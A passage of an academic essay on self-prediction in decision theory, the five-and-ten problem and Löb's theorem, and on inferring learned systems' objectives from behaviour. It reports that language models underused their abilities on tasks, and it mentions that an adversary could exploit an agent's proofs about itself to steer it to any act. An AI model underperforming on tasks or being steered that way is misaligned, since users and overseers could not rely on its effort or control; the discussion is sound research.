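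The main argument for the strong thesis relies on betting. On a view going back to Frank Ramsey, a person's probability for something is the rate at which she would bet on it. If she thinks £90 is a fair price for a bet that pays £200 if it rains, her probability of rain is 90/200, or 0.45. Spohn argued that this method fails when people bet on their own acts, and Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs his argument with numbers like those below. A diner prefers white wine to red, and the difference is worth £4 to her. If a bet on her having red costs £10 and pays £15, she gains £5 by taking the bet and ordering red, which outweighs her preference for white. If the bet costs £4 and pays £6, the ratio of price to prize is the same, but she would gain only £2, so she declines the bet and orders white. Her willingness to bet depends on the gain and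 not on the ratio, so no ratio measures how likely she thinks she is to have red.

Levi argues that if the diner did have a betting rate, it would be extreme. Suppose she prefers red, and someone offers her a bet that pays £10 if she has it. She is choosing the wine and deciding about the bet at the same time, so she can buy the bet and order the red. She won't lose money at any price up to £10, so her betting rate for red is 10/10, or 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will have red, and by the weak thesis white is no longer an option for her. The same would be true of every choice, so nobody would ever have an option that was not worth choosing, and the principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the diner should have probabilities for her options. He allows that she could have them without contradicting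 herself, provided she doesn't use them to work out what her options are worth, but he thinks they would then be useless.

Rabinowicz replies that a diner may be willing to buy the bet *and* order red without being willing to buy the bet on its own. Similarly, a motorist behind a slow lorry may be ready to pull out and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will pull out. Levi answers that a deliberating diner controls both the bet and the wine, so she cannot have such a doubt. Rabinowicz accepts that she has no betting rate for her own options and concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates.

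That seems to be the right conclusion, because bets can also fail to measure a person's probabilities when nobody is deliberating. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he would lie awake worrying about the money. The bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure, but he had a probability before anyone offered him the bet.

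Hájek also questions whether the diner must be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is, she may not have worked out which wine is best. This second point is probably the best reply to the smoker's puzzle too. While the smoker is comparing her options, she doesn't yet know how she will judge, and once she knows, she has finished comparing them. She is still able to smoke after she is certain that she won't, just as a diner who is certain to order red is able to order white.

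Spohn argues more simply that probabilities for one's own acts play no part in choosing, because people choose the act they like most, however probable it is. Rabinowicz answers that someone might use such probabilities to decide which options deserve little thought. And if she had good evidence yesterday about what she would order tonight, it is unclear why she should discard it when she opens the menu. Hájek adds that the strong thesis would rule out probabilities for other events too. If he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and thinks his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq, the thesis also forbids him to have a probability that she will worry.

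Predicting one's own later choices is often useful in deciding what to do now. A smoker who is trying to quit and expects to give in at a party has a reason to stay at home. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) defends some such uses, arguing that the case against self-prediction does not support a blanket ban.

The decision theorist James Joyce rejects the strong thesis for a different reason. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he argues that an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it. She can therefore create new evidence about her act, which outweighs whatever her past behaviour suggested. On his view, she may have beliefs about her act while deliberating, but she may also ignore the existing evidence about what she is likely to do.

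Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words, since what Joyce calls a belief about one's act is what Ramsey would call an intention. They compare deliberating with being asked whether you believe that it is raining, which you answer by considering the weather rather than your own mind. Likewise, the diner answers "Will I have the red?" by considering the wine. If they are right, she can have a probability for ordering red, but it should normally result from her comparison of the wines, not serve as an input to it.

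### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory ranks an act by how good things are likely to be given that the agent does it. If $u(A,S)$ is how much she values doing $A$ in situation $S$, the value of $A$ is

$$V(A) = \sum_S P(S \mid A)\,u(A,S).$$

In Jeffrey's version, which Lewis used in his proof, acts have probabilities like everything else, and $P(S \mid A)$ is a ratio with $P(A)$ as its denominator. If the agent has no probability for $A$, or is certain that she won't do it, the theory leaves the value of $A$ undefined.

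Rabinowicz points out that an agent could have the conditional probability without having a probability for the act. Someone can be confident that a glass would break if dropped and have no opinion about whether anyone will drop it. This revision changes little in evidential decision theory, except that the theory has to give up Jeffrey's idea of treating acts like any other events. Levi accepts the revised version, and Hájek would prefer to treat conditional probabilities as basic anyway.

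Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about, even if doing them would also be evidence of something good or bad. The formula in Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, is

$$U(A) = \sum_K P(K)\,u(A,K),$$

where each $K$ is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. $P(A)$ doesn't appear in it, so the strong thesis seems harmless. But the probability of an act can affect $P(K)$.

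In a well-known example, a man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Suppose that Death has picked the city by predicting where the man will be, and that such predictions are right 90 per cent of the time. If the man thinks he is 80 per cent likely to go to Damascus, the probability that Death is waiting there is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

So Aleppo looks safer, and he starts to favour it. But the more likely he is to go to Aleppo, the more likely Death is to be waiting there. The cities look equally dangerous only when he thinks he is equally likely to go to either. If he had no probability for his own act, he would have none for where Death is, and couldn't use the formula to rank the cities.

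Hájek takes cases like this to show that decision theory sometimes needs probabilities for acts. Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a process in which the agent keeps revising these probabilities until they settle. Levi draws the opposite conclusion from Newcomb's problem. In that problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or also take a smaller sum beside it. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if it foresaw that the agent would take the box alone. To compare the theories, we have to give probabilities to the predictions, and these determine the probabilities of the agent's own options. Levi therefore denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. This is hard to accept, since people could apparently face such a choice and would have to do something.

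### The five-and-ten problem

The smoker escapes her puzzle because she cannot know her judgement before she makes it, but a program that can reason about its own code might not escape. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The agent is the program A, and its environment is the program U, which returns the number of dollars the agent gets. Each program can refer to its own code and the other's.

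```
A():  search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
          "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y",
          where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
      if the search turns up a proof with x greater than y, return 5
      otherwise, return 10

U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent takes the ten unless it proves that the five pays more. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the five, even though the five pays less.

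The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns systems of proof that can reason about what they can prove. By Löb's theorem, if such a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can prove $P$. With $\Box$ for "it is provable that", this is

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let $L$ be the sentence "if $L$ is provable, then $P$". Suppose that $L$ is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that $L$ is provable. Combining this with $L$, it can prove $P$. We are assuming that if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true. So if $L$ is provable, then $P$ is true. This is the sentence $L$, so we have now proved $L$. Since $L$ is provable, $P$ follows.

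For the agent, let $P$ be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument then runs:

1. Suppose that $P$ is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it returns 5.
2. The environment then returns 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. The agent does not return 10. In standard logic, an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
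4. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent can prove this, because it has the code of both programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The proof is valid and $P$ is true, but the agent misuses the result. "If A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, but the program treats it as information about what the ten would pay. "If A() = 10 then U() = 10" is also true, and it follows directly from the environment's code. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of $P$ "spurious".

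Searching for longer doesn't help, since it only makes the agent more certain to find the spurious proof. We could have the agent try short proofs first and act on the first one that gives a value to each option. It would then take the ten, because the true payoffs are easy to prove here. But if we rewrote the environment to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the spurious proof could be the shortest.

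People take the ten dollars without difficulty, but nobody has a satisfactory formal account of how they compare it with an option they know they won't take. Demski and Garrabrant raise this problem without predicting that intelligent machines will take the smaller amount.

### Repairs and their costs

An agent that finds a proof about its own act might comply with it or defy it. Complying is dangerous. Suppose an agent takes the five whenever it finds a proof that it will. Then a proof that it takes the five would make it take the five, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an adversary could use a proof like this to make the agent do anything.

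A defiant agent first looks for a proof that it will not take a given bill. If it finds one, it takes that bill. This blocks the spurious proof that "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The environment's code implies that the ten pays 10, so anyone who could prove that statement could also prove that the agent won't take the ten. If the agent searched long enough, it would find this second proof and take the ten. That conclusion would then be false, so neither proof exists if the system proves only truths. In effect, the programmer has built in Levi's weak thesis, because the agent can never prove that it will reject an option.

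The agent must therefore be ready to do something terrible if it ever proves that it won't. For example, it might also be able to burn both bills. If an error in its proof system then let it prove that it wouldn't burn them, it would. It also can't prove that it will take the ten, even if this is obvious to us, so it can't use that fact in its plans. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a similar person, who does the opposite of any prediction he sees, including his own. Even someone with complete information about him can't show him a correct prediction.

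Another repair is to make the agent choose at random now and then. If it takes the bill it doesn't favour once in every hundred rounds on average, it will eventually take the ten and learn what it is worth. The agent must not be able to predict these rounds, or it could treat them as a special case and learn nothing about the others. The direct cost is small, because an agent that has learned to favour the ten loses only five cents a round on average by taking the five once in a hundred rounds. But the method requires many similar choices, and some options are too dangerous to try even once.

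An agent can also draw the wrong conclusions from its random choices. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard to an interviewer who can read its code. An occasional random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or might not think it worth punishing. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent with a settled policy of stealing. If the agent learned about stealing only from its random thefts, it would overestimate the benefit of that policy.

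An agent that is only uncertain about what it will do has a worse basis for judging its options than one that deliberately randomises. Suppose an agent always turns left, and thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Its probability of disaster given that it turns right is well defined, but the agent can't learn anything about the road on the right from that probability.

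The most natural fix is to work out what an option would pay by running the environment's code instead of using proofs. If we replace A() with 10 in the code and run it, the result is 10. If we replace it with 5, the result is 5. This is an intervention on the act, and the result doesn't depend on which bill the agent actually takes.

It is hard to know what to replace when we ask what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Suppose that the environment contains an exact copy of the agent, and each must choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Refusing is therefore better for the agent if we replace only its own choice, but cooperating is better if we replace the copy's choice too. Demski and Garrabrant think that most of the difficulty is in deciding where the agent ends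 and the rest of the world begins. Also, given the agent's code, it is logically impossible for it to return anything except what it does return, and most theories of what would have happened don't cover impossible suppositions.

One could also change the agent's logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this. In ordinary logics of knowledge, for example, whatever an agent knows is true. If a system can prove this of every sentence, by Löb's theorem it can prove every sentence, including false ones. An agent can avoid that result only by giving up some natural assumption about its own reasoning.

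### Intentions that make themselves true

The agent that complies with proofs about itself does crudely what J. David Velleman thinks people do all the time. In *Practical Reflection* (1989) he argues that an intention is a belief that brings about its own truth. He begins with a man who is walking up Fifth Avenue, suddenly realises that he doesn't know what he is doing there, and stops. Velleman thinks people want to know what they are doing. If the diner believes she is about to order red, this desire gives her a motive to order it, since otherwise she would not be doing what she thought she was doing, and so her belief helps cause the order.

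Velleman concludes that she has "epistemic freedom". Before she decides, the evidence may favour white, but she would not be mistaken to believe that she will have red, because believing it will make it true. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* notes that accounts of this kind might also explain how we know what we are doing. That would help explain Anscombe's claim that the man at the pump knows what he is doing without observation.

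Paul Grice objected that if intentions were beliefs, forming one would be licensed wishful thinking. Velleman can reply that wishful thinking is a fault because wishing doesn't make things true, whereas here believing does. He has more trouble explaining people who intend to do something but doubt that they will succeed, like Davidson's man making ten carbon copies. Velleman could say that the man believes only that he will try.

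We also need to distinguish intentions from other predictions about oneself. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer whose brain contains a chip that lets neuroscientists control what she thinks and does. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. She predicts that she will go, but she hasn't decided to. On Velleman's account, she hasn't decided because the chip will make her walk whether or not she expects to. *Prediction and Decision* treats her view of the future as a prediction if it is supported by evidence about what is likely, and as a decision if it is supported by reasons for acting.

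Velleman's account also needs something like those reasons. "I will have the red" and "I will have the white" would each come true if the diner believed it, so she can't choose between them by asking which is true. Velleman says people favour the act that makes most sense to them, given what they know about their own wants and habits. But the act that makes most sense to a person with bad habits may not be the one she judges best. For the diner's judgement to explain her choice, her comparison of the wines has to determine which belief she adopts.

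The five-and-ten agent compares the two bills incorrectly. Believing that it will take the five can cause it to do so, but believing that the ten would pay nothing can't make the ten worthless, because its value doesn't depend on whether anyone takes it. So an agent can coherently think "I will take the ten because I judge it better", as long as it did not rank the bills by assuming which one it would take.

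The man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo can't regard a judgement that either city is safer as the cause of his choice. As soon as he judges Aleppo safer and expects to act on that judgement, he has evidence that Death is in Aleppo. An agent can therefore knowingly act on a judgement only if she would still hold it after learning that she had made it. Such a judgement can still be wrong, since the five-and-ten agent can know everything about its own reasoning and still take the five instead of the ten.

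The smoker's judgement passes both tests. What cigarettes do to her doesn't depend on her decision, and she doesn't change her mind when she notices that she has decided to refuse. So she can coherently think that she is refusing because she judges it best. But she would be wrong if she would have refused out of habit anyway.

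## The view that a learned system's choices are explained by its objective

Training adjusts a system until it does well by some standard. Asking what would meet that standard is therefore often the best way to predict what the system will do, even in situations that never came up in training. This is the main argument for explaining a learned system's choices by its objective. For example, nobody can predict AlphaZero's next move by working through its several million weights by hand, but a strong player can often predict it by asking which move would win.

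### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett named this way of predicting things in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We could predict a chess computer's next move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. If we knew its program, we could predict the move by assuming the program works as designed. Or we could treat the computer as a rational agent that knows the rules and wants to win, and ask what such an agent would do. Dennett calls this last method the intentional stance. It requires no knowledge of the circuits or the program, and for a complicated machine it may be the only method anyone has time to use.

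Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it, and that nothing more is needed. One objection is that we could then say that a lectern wants to stay where it is. Dennett answers that attributing this desire to the lectern doesn't help us predict anything, because we already knew it would stay put, whereas attributing desires to the chess computer helps a great deal.

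He also thinks that someone who predicted everything by physics would miss something. Martians who could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as she ordered shares would not see that she would have placed the same order by telephone if her keyboard had broken. Her wanting the shares explains what the two sets of movements have in common, much as the water's temperature explained the cracked flask in Pettit's theory of program explanation.

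But predicting behaviour successfully from a desire does not show that the desire caused it. One of the two delivery robots described earlier compares stored action values, and the other may only have a habit of turning right. If they behave alike everywhere, the intentional stance works equally well for both, so Dennett has to say that they want the same thing. A causalist will ask whether anything inside each robot corresponds to that desire.

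### Scoring how well an objective predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a numerical measure on Dennett's idea. Suppose that a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. The mouse can smell where the cheese is, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The measure is meant to capture how strongly this behaviour suggests that the mouse is after the cheese.

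We can't just compare the mouse with a perfect cheese-seeker, because a perfect one would never go the wrong way and this mouse sometimes does. MacDermott and colleagues instead use a whole range of imperfect ones. If $Q(s,a)$ is the utility to expect from action $a$ in situation $s$, an imperfect maximiser takes the action with probability

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}.$$

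When $\beta$ is 0, the maximiser chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, it takes the best action more often. When there are several decisions in a row, $Q$ also allows for imperfect later choices. The score uses the $\beta$ that best predicts the agent's behaviour. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the maximiser assigns to the agent's actions, minus the same average for random choice.

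Let the utility be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best $\beta$ is then $\ln 2$, which gives going towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The score is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that wandered at random would score 0. Scores are higher when there are more options, because picking the best one is then less likely to be luck. A chess player who always found the single best move among 30 would score $\ln 30$, or about 3.4, per move.

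If we don't know the agent's goal, we can try many utility functions and keep the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. They made the goal area larger and calculated the best policy each time. As the area grew, the policy's score for the reward it was designed to maximise fell, because more policies would have done well on that reward. But its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, so it looked like the policy of an agent that cared only about that part. The objective that best predicts a system's behaviour can therefore be narrower than the reward the system was designed to maximise, even when the system maximises that reward perfectly.

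The score also can't distinguish ends from means. If the mouse's movements affect whether it eats only by affecting where it ends up, then it scores at least as high for ending up in certain places as for eating. MacDermott and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They point out that this lets an observer find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting to see whether the agent achieves it. But the observer may not be able to tell what that goal is.

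Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still want cheese that it couldn't eat until tomorrow. Goals are harder to identify when there are other agents. If a second mouse sees the first walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may be reasoning about the second in the same way. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

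MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this. They say their score measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and that a low score may only mean the observer chose the wrong variables. We can also swap the pieces of cheese to test whether the mouse wants this piece or any cheese. But there will always be more such questions than anyone has tested, and the objection is stronger for systems whose possible goals are harder to list than a mouse's.

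### Language models and the goals in their prompts

A language model can fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't make full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

$$\frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of random choice}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{result of random choice}}.$$

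In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement has some error. Suppose that towers of two random blocks average 15 centimetres, that the model's towers average 17, and that they would average 18 if it measured as carefully as it can. Its score is then 2/3. Everitt and colleagues gave the model a separate task, estimating the height of one block, to find out how carefully it can measure. They used its errors in that task to simulate the towers it would build if it took the same care in the full task.

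The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Most models fell short of a full score on at least some tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. These models are now several generations old, so we can learn little from their scores about current ones. But the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something about the model and not just the task.

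A low score doesn't show that a model has no objective, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursue the goal in the prompt. They note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measuring. A model that trades height against effort may be pursuing that combined goal very well.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, directly compared a model with an ideal one. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square in grids that varied in size and number of walls, and for which they could calculate the shortest route. The model made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant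 difference. We should expect this if the model's moves depend on where the goal is rather than on a habit such as heading for the bottom right.

They then added a key to some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them. In this setting, 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

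So "it is trying to reach the goal" predicts most of what the model does, but its mistakes are not random in the way MacDermott and colleagues assume for imperfect maximisers. The model may put some value on having keys, or it may value only reaching the goal and wrongly expect the key to be useful, as keys usually are in games. Its moves on these grids fit both explanations.

### Splitting the objective into parts

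Most objectives are mixtures. The makers of a self-driving car might reward it for progress, safety and comfort, and penalise it for using fuel. If the car learns only total action values, they show which route it ranks higher but not what made the difference. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, describe how it works. The reward for each action is the sum of several types of reward $c$. Since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, the action value is a sum as well:

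$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

The system learns a separate $Q_c$ for each type of reward and takes the action with the highest total. To explain a choice between two actions, we compare them part by part. Suppose that the car takes the motorway instead of driving through the town:

| | Motorway | Town | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| Safety | −1 | −4 | +3 |
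| Comfort | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Fuel | −9 | −5 | −4 |
| **Total** | 5 | 0 | +5 |

With dozens of types of reward, a full table would be hard to take in. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a remedy, the minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The motorway's only disadvantage is the extra fuel, which counts for 4 points. Progress counts for 5, so the minimal sufficient explanation is progress alone. If the extra fuel had counted for 6, the explanation would have needed both progress and safety.

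An advantage that is sufficient in this sense need not have made a difference to the choice. Progress did make a difference in the table, because the other advantages come to 4, which only balances the fuel, so without progress the motorway would have had no net advantage. Suppose instead that the extra fuel had counted for only 2 against the motorway. Progress alone would still outweigh it, and so would safety alone. If an engineer had then set the difference in progress to zero, the car would still have taken the motorway, by 4 to 2.

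The explanation also depends on how the makers divide up the reward. Suppose they had split progress into 3 points for arriving sooner and 2 for not having to stop. No single advantage would then outweigh the fuel, so the smallest sufficient set would have two members, and three different pairs would be sufficient. The totals and the choice would stay the same, but the explanation would change. Rajcic and Søgaard's worry about how finely to describe a goal therefore applies even when we know everything about the reward.

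Reward decomposition is one of many methods for explaining systems trained by reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts the methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. Some researchers train readable policies, such as decision trees or sets of rules. Others train a readable copy of an unreadable policy, or summarise a policy by showing what it does at important moments. Reward decomposition mainly explains single actions, and unlike most explanations of neural networks, it uses numbers that the system itself uses to choose. A policy that doesn't compare action values has no such numbers to split. Counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the system to act differently, are the closest to the intervention test, but Saulières notes that few methods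 give them.

### Whether people understand the explanations

Anderson and colleagues tested reward decomposition on 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched a program play a simple war game in which it had to attack one of four areas each turn. One group saw bars showing the parts of each action value. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the program's values. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Afterwards, the participants described how the program made its decisions. Only the group that saw both bars and maps did significantly better than the group that saw neither.

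The bars also revealed a mistake in the program's values that its behaviour didn't show. During training, the program had sometimes attacked its own side because its learning method includes some random moves. Its values for attacking the enemy therefore still included a large expected penalty for harming friends, even though the trained program seemed never to attack a friend if it could avoid it. Eight people noticed the mistake, and all of them had seen the bars. Someone who knew only that the program's objective was to maximise its score would have had no reason to suspect it.

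Understanding the program's values did not always help people predict its moves. On some turns, every group did worse than guessing. On three others, the people who had seen both kinds of explanation did worst and those who had seen neither did best. Some people who had seen both tried to use everything they had been shown, when a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy" would have given the right answer.

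In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to identify the priorities of several programs that drove on a motorway or played Pacman. Reward decomposition helped more than summaries of important moments did, but the summaries also helped when the programs' priorities were similar.

Their Pacman programs show why people can't infer a system's priorities from its reward alone. An ordinary pill was worth 1 point and a ghost at least 20, but the maze had so many pills that a program trained on these rewards concentrated on the pills.

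Both studies measured how well people understood values that the programs used to choose their moves. They don't show whether people would notice if the displayed values had no effect on the choice.

### Different rewards with the same best policy

When we don't know the reward, we may try to infer it from what the system does. But many rewards lead to the same behaviour. For example, multiplying every reward by 2 doesn't change which policy is best. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a much larger class of such changes, known as potential-based shaping.

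Suppose a warehouse robot starts its shift at a charger and finishes it at a loading dock. It can go straight to the dock or stop at a shelf on the way to pick up a parcel. We give each of the three places a number, called its potential. The shelf's potential is 10, and the charger and the dock each have a potential of 0. Whenever the robot moves, we add to its reward the potential of the place it reaches and subtract the potential of the place it leaves.

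| Move | Original reward | Change in potential | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger to dock | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Charger to shelf | 0 | +10 | 10 |
| Shelf to dock | 5 | −10 | −5 |
| Shelf to charger | −1 | −10 | −11 |

Under the original reward, going straight to the dock brings 3 and going by way of the shelf brings 0 + 5 = 5. Under the new reward, the totals are 3 and 10 − 5 = 5, so the best route is the same. The robot can't gain by visiting the shelf repeatedly, because it loses the 10 points every time it leaves. Yet the original reward suggests that the robot puts up with a trip to the shelf in order to make a delivery, while the new one suggests that it enjoys visiting the shelf and dislikes delivering.

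The same reasoning works in general. If the system counts each later reward for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, the added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is the potential. When we add these up along a route, everything cancels except the potential of the starting point, as long as the final place has a potential of 0. Each new action value is therefore

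$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

All the actions available in a given place lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the only other change to the reward that is safe in every environment is multiplying it by a positive number.

Watching the system learn may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a system trained with such a potential makes the same updates as one that has no added reward but begins with different action values. For a broad class of policies, the two are indistinguishable by their behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines several kinds of evidence about rewards, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action. It finds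 that several rewards often fit even unlimited data equally well.

Shaping is less of a problem for reward decomposition than one might expect. If the makers of the warehouse robot had treated the added reward as a separate type, its contribution would be the same for every action available in a given place, so it would cancel out when we compared two of those actions.

We can also tell some of these rewards apart by changing the environment. Suppose the robot may now end its shift at the shelf. If it is maximising the original reward, it will still carry on to the dock, because stopping at the shelf would earn it nothing, but if it is maximising the new reward, it will stop at the shelf and keep the 10 points. So "it wants to make deliveries" and "it wants to visit the shelf" are different hypotheses, even though watching the robot do its usual job couldn't distinguish them.

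### Maximising a reward and minimising its opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no change of environment can remove. Most attempts to infer rewards assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so we have to infer both what they want and how they go about getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever turns a reward into behaviour, including all of an agent's biases. A planner $p$ and a reward $R$ are a possible explanation of a policy if $p(R)$ is that policy.

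Suppose instead that the warehouse robot minimises reward, and that the sign of each original reward is reversed. Going straight to the dock brings −3 and going by way of the shelf brings −5. Since −5 is lower, the robot goes by way of the shelf, as before. In any environment, an agent that minimises $-R$ does exactly what an agent that maximises $R$ does. The same is true of planners that are neither perfect maximisers nor perfect minimisers. For any planner $p$, we can define its opposite by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Applying $-p$ to $-R$ then gives $p(R)$, because the two minus signs cancel. So for every account of what a person wants, there is another that fits her behaviour equally well, on which she wants the exact opposite and is very bad at getting it.

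Nobody would believe the second account, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it is almost as simple as the first, so we can't reject it as needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and adding two minus signs makes a program only slightly longer.

Some absurd explanations may even be simpler than the right one. Suppose we say that at every moment a person wants only to do exactly what she is doing. This explains her behaviour perfectly, and the program for it can't be much longer than the program for the correct planner and reward. Applying the correct planner to the correct reward gives her behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into the absurd explanation. But a realistic explanation has to contain the details of all her biases. In one experiment, for example, thinking about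 the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so these results hold only for languages in which steps such as changing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue but don't prove that realistic explanations are more complicated. Their case doesn't depend on that claim, because if the opposite account is about as simple as the right one, preferring simple explanations won't rule it out.

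MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same two problems. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would score 0.69 for wanting it, the same score as a mouse that always went towards it. And any system that never acts at random can get the highest possible score for wanting to perform its own actions.

### Which assumptions would settle the objective

Some simple assumptions rule out the most absurd explanations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random choice would, which assumes that agents are at least somewhat good at getting what they want. They also advise looking for goals among the effects of a system's actions, not among the actions themselves. Both assumptions seem reasonable, but neither comes from the data.

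For a machine, the difference between maximising $R$ and minimising $-R$ may be only one of notation. If an engineer changed the sign of every score in a chess program and had it choose the lowest score instead of the highest, the program would hardly have a new aim. For a person the difference is real, because what she wants affects how she feels as well as what she does. If she got the opposite of what she wanted every day, she would presumably be miserable. So the worry about minus signs seems less serious for chess programs than for people.

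Even if we rule out a perfect reversal, ordinary mistakes are still possible. For example, we don't know whether GPT-OSS-20B valued the useless key or misjudged what it was for. If further tests showed that the model stopped collecting keys once it had seen that they opened nothing, that would suggest a mistaken belief. If it went on collecting them, it might value them, or it might be slow to learn. To decide between these, we have to assume something about how well it learns.

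Arghal and colleagues list the conditions under which an observer could in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour alone. The observer must be free to design environments and test the agent in them. The agent must be able to see everything relevant, choose the best available action every time, and perform as well in new environments as in familiar ones. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions, and their results support this view, since the model made more mistakes on larger grids.

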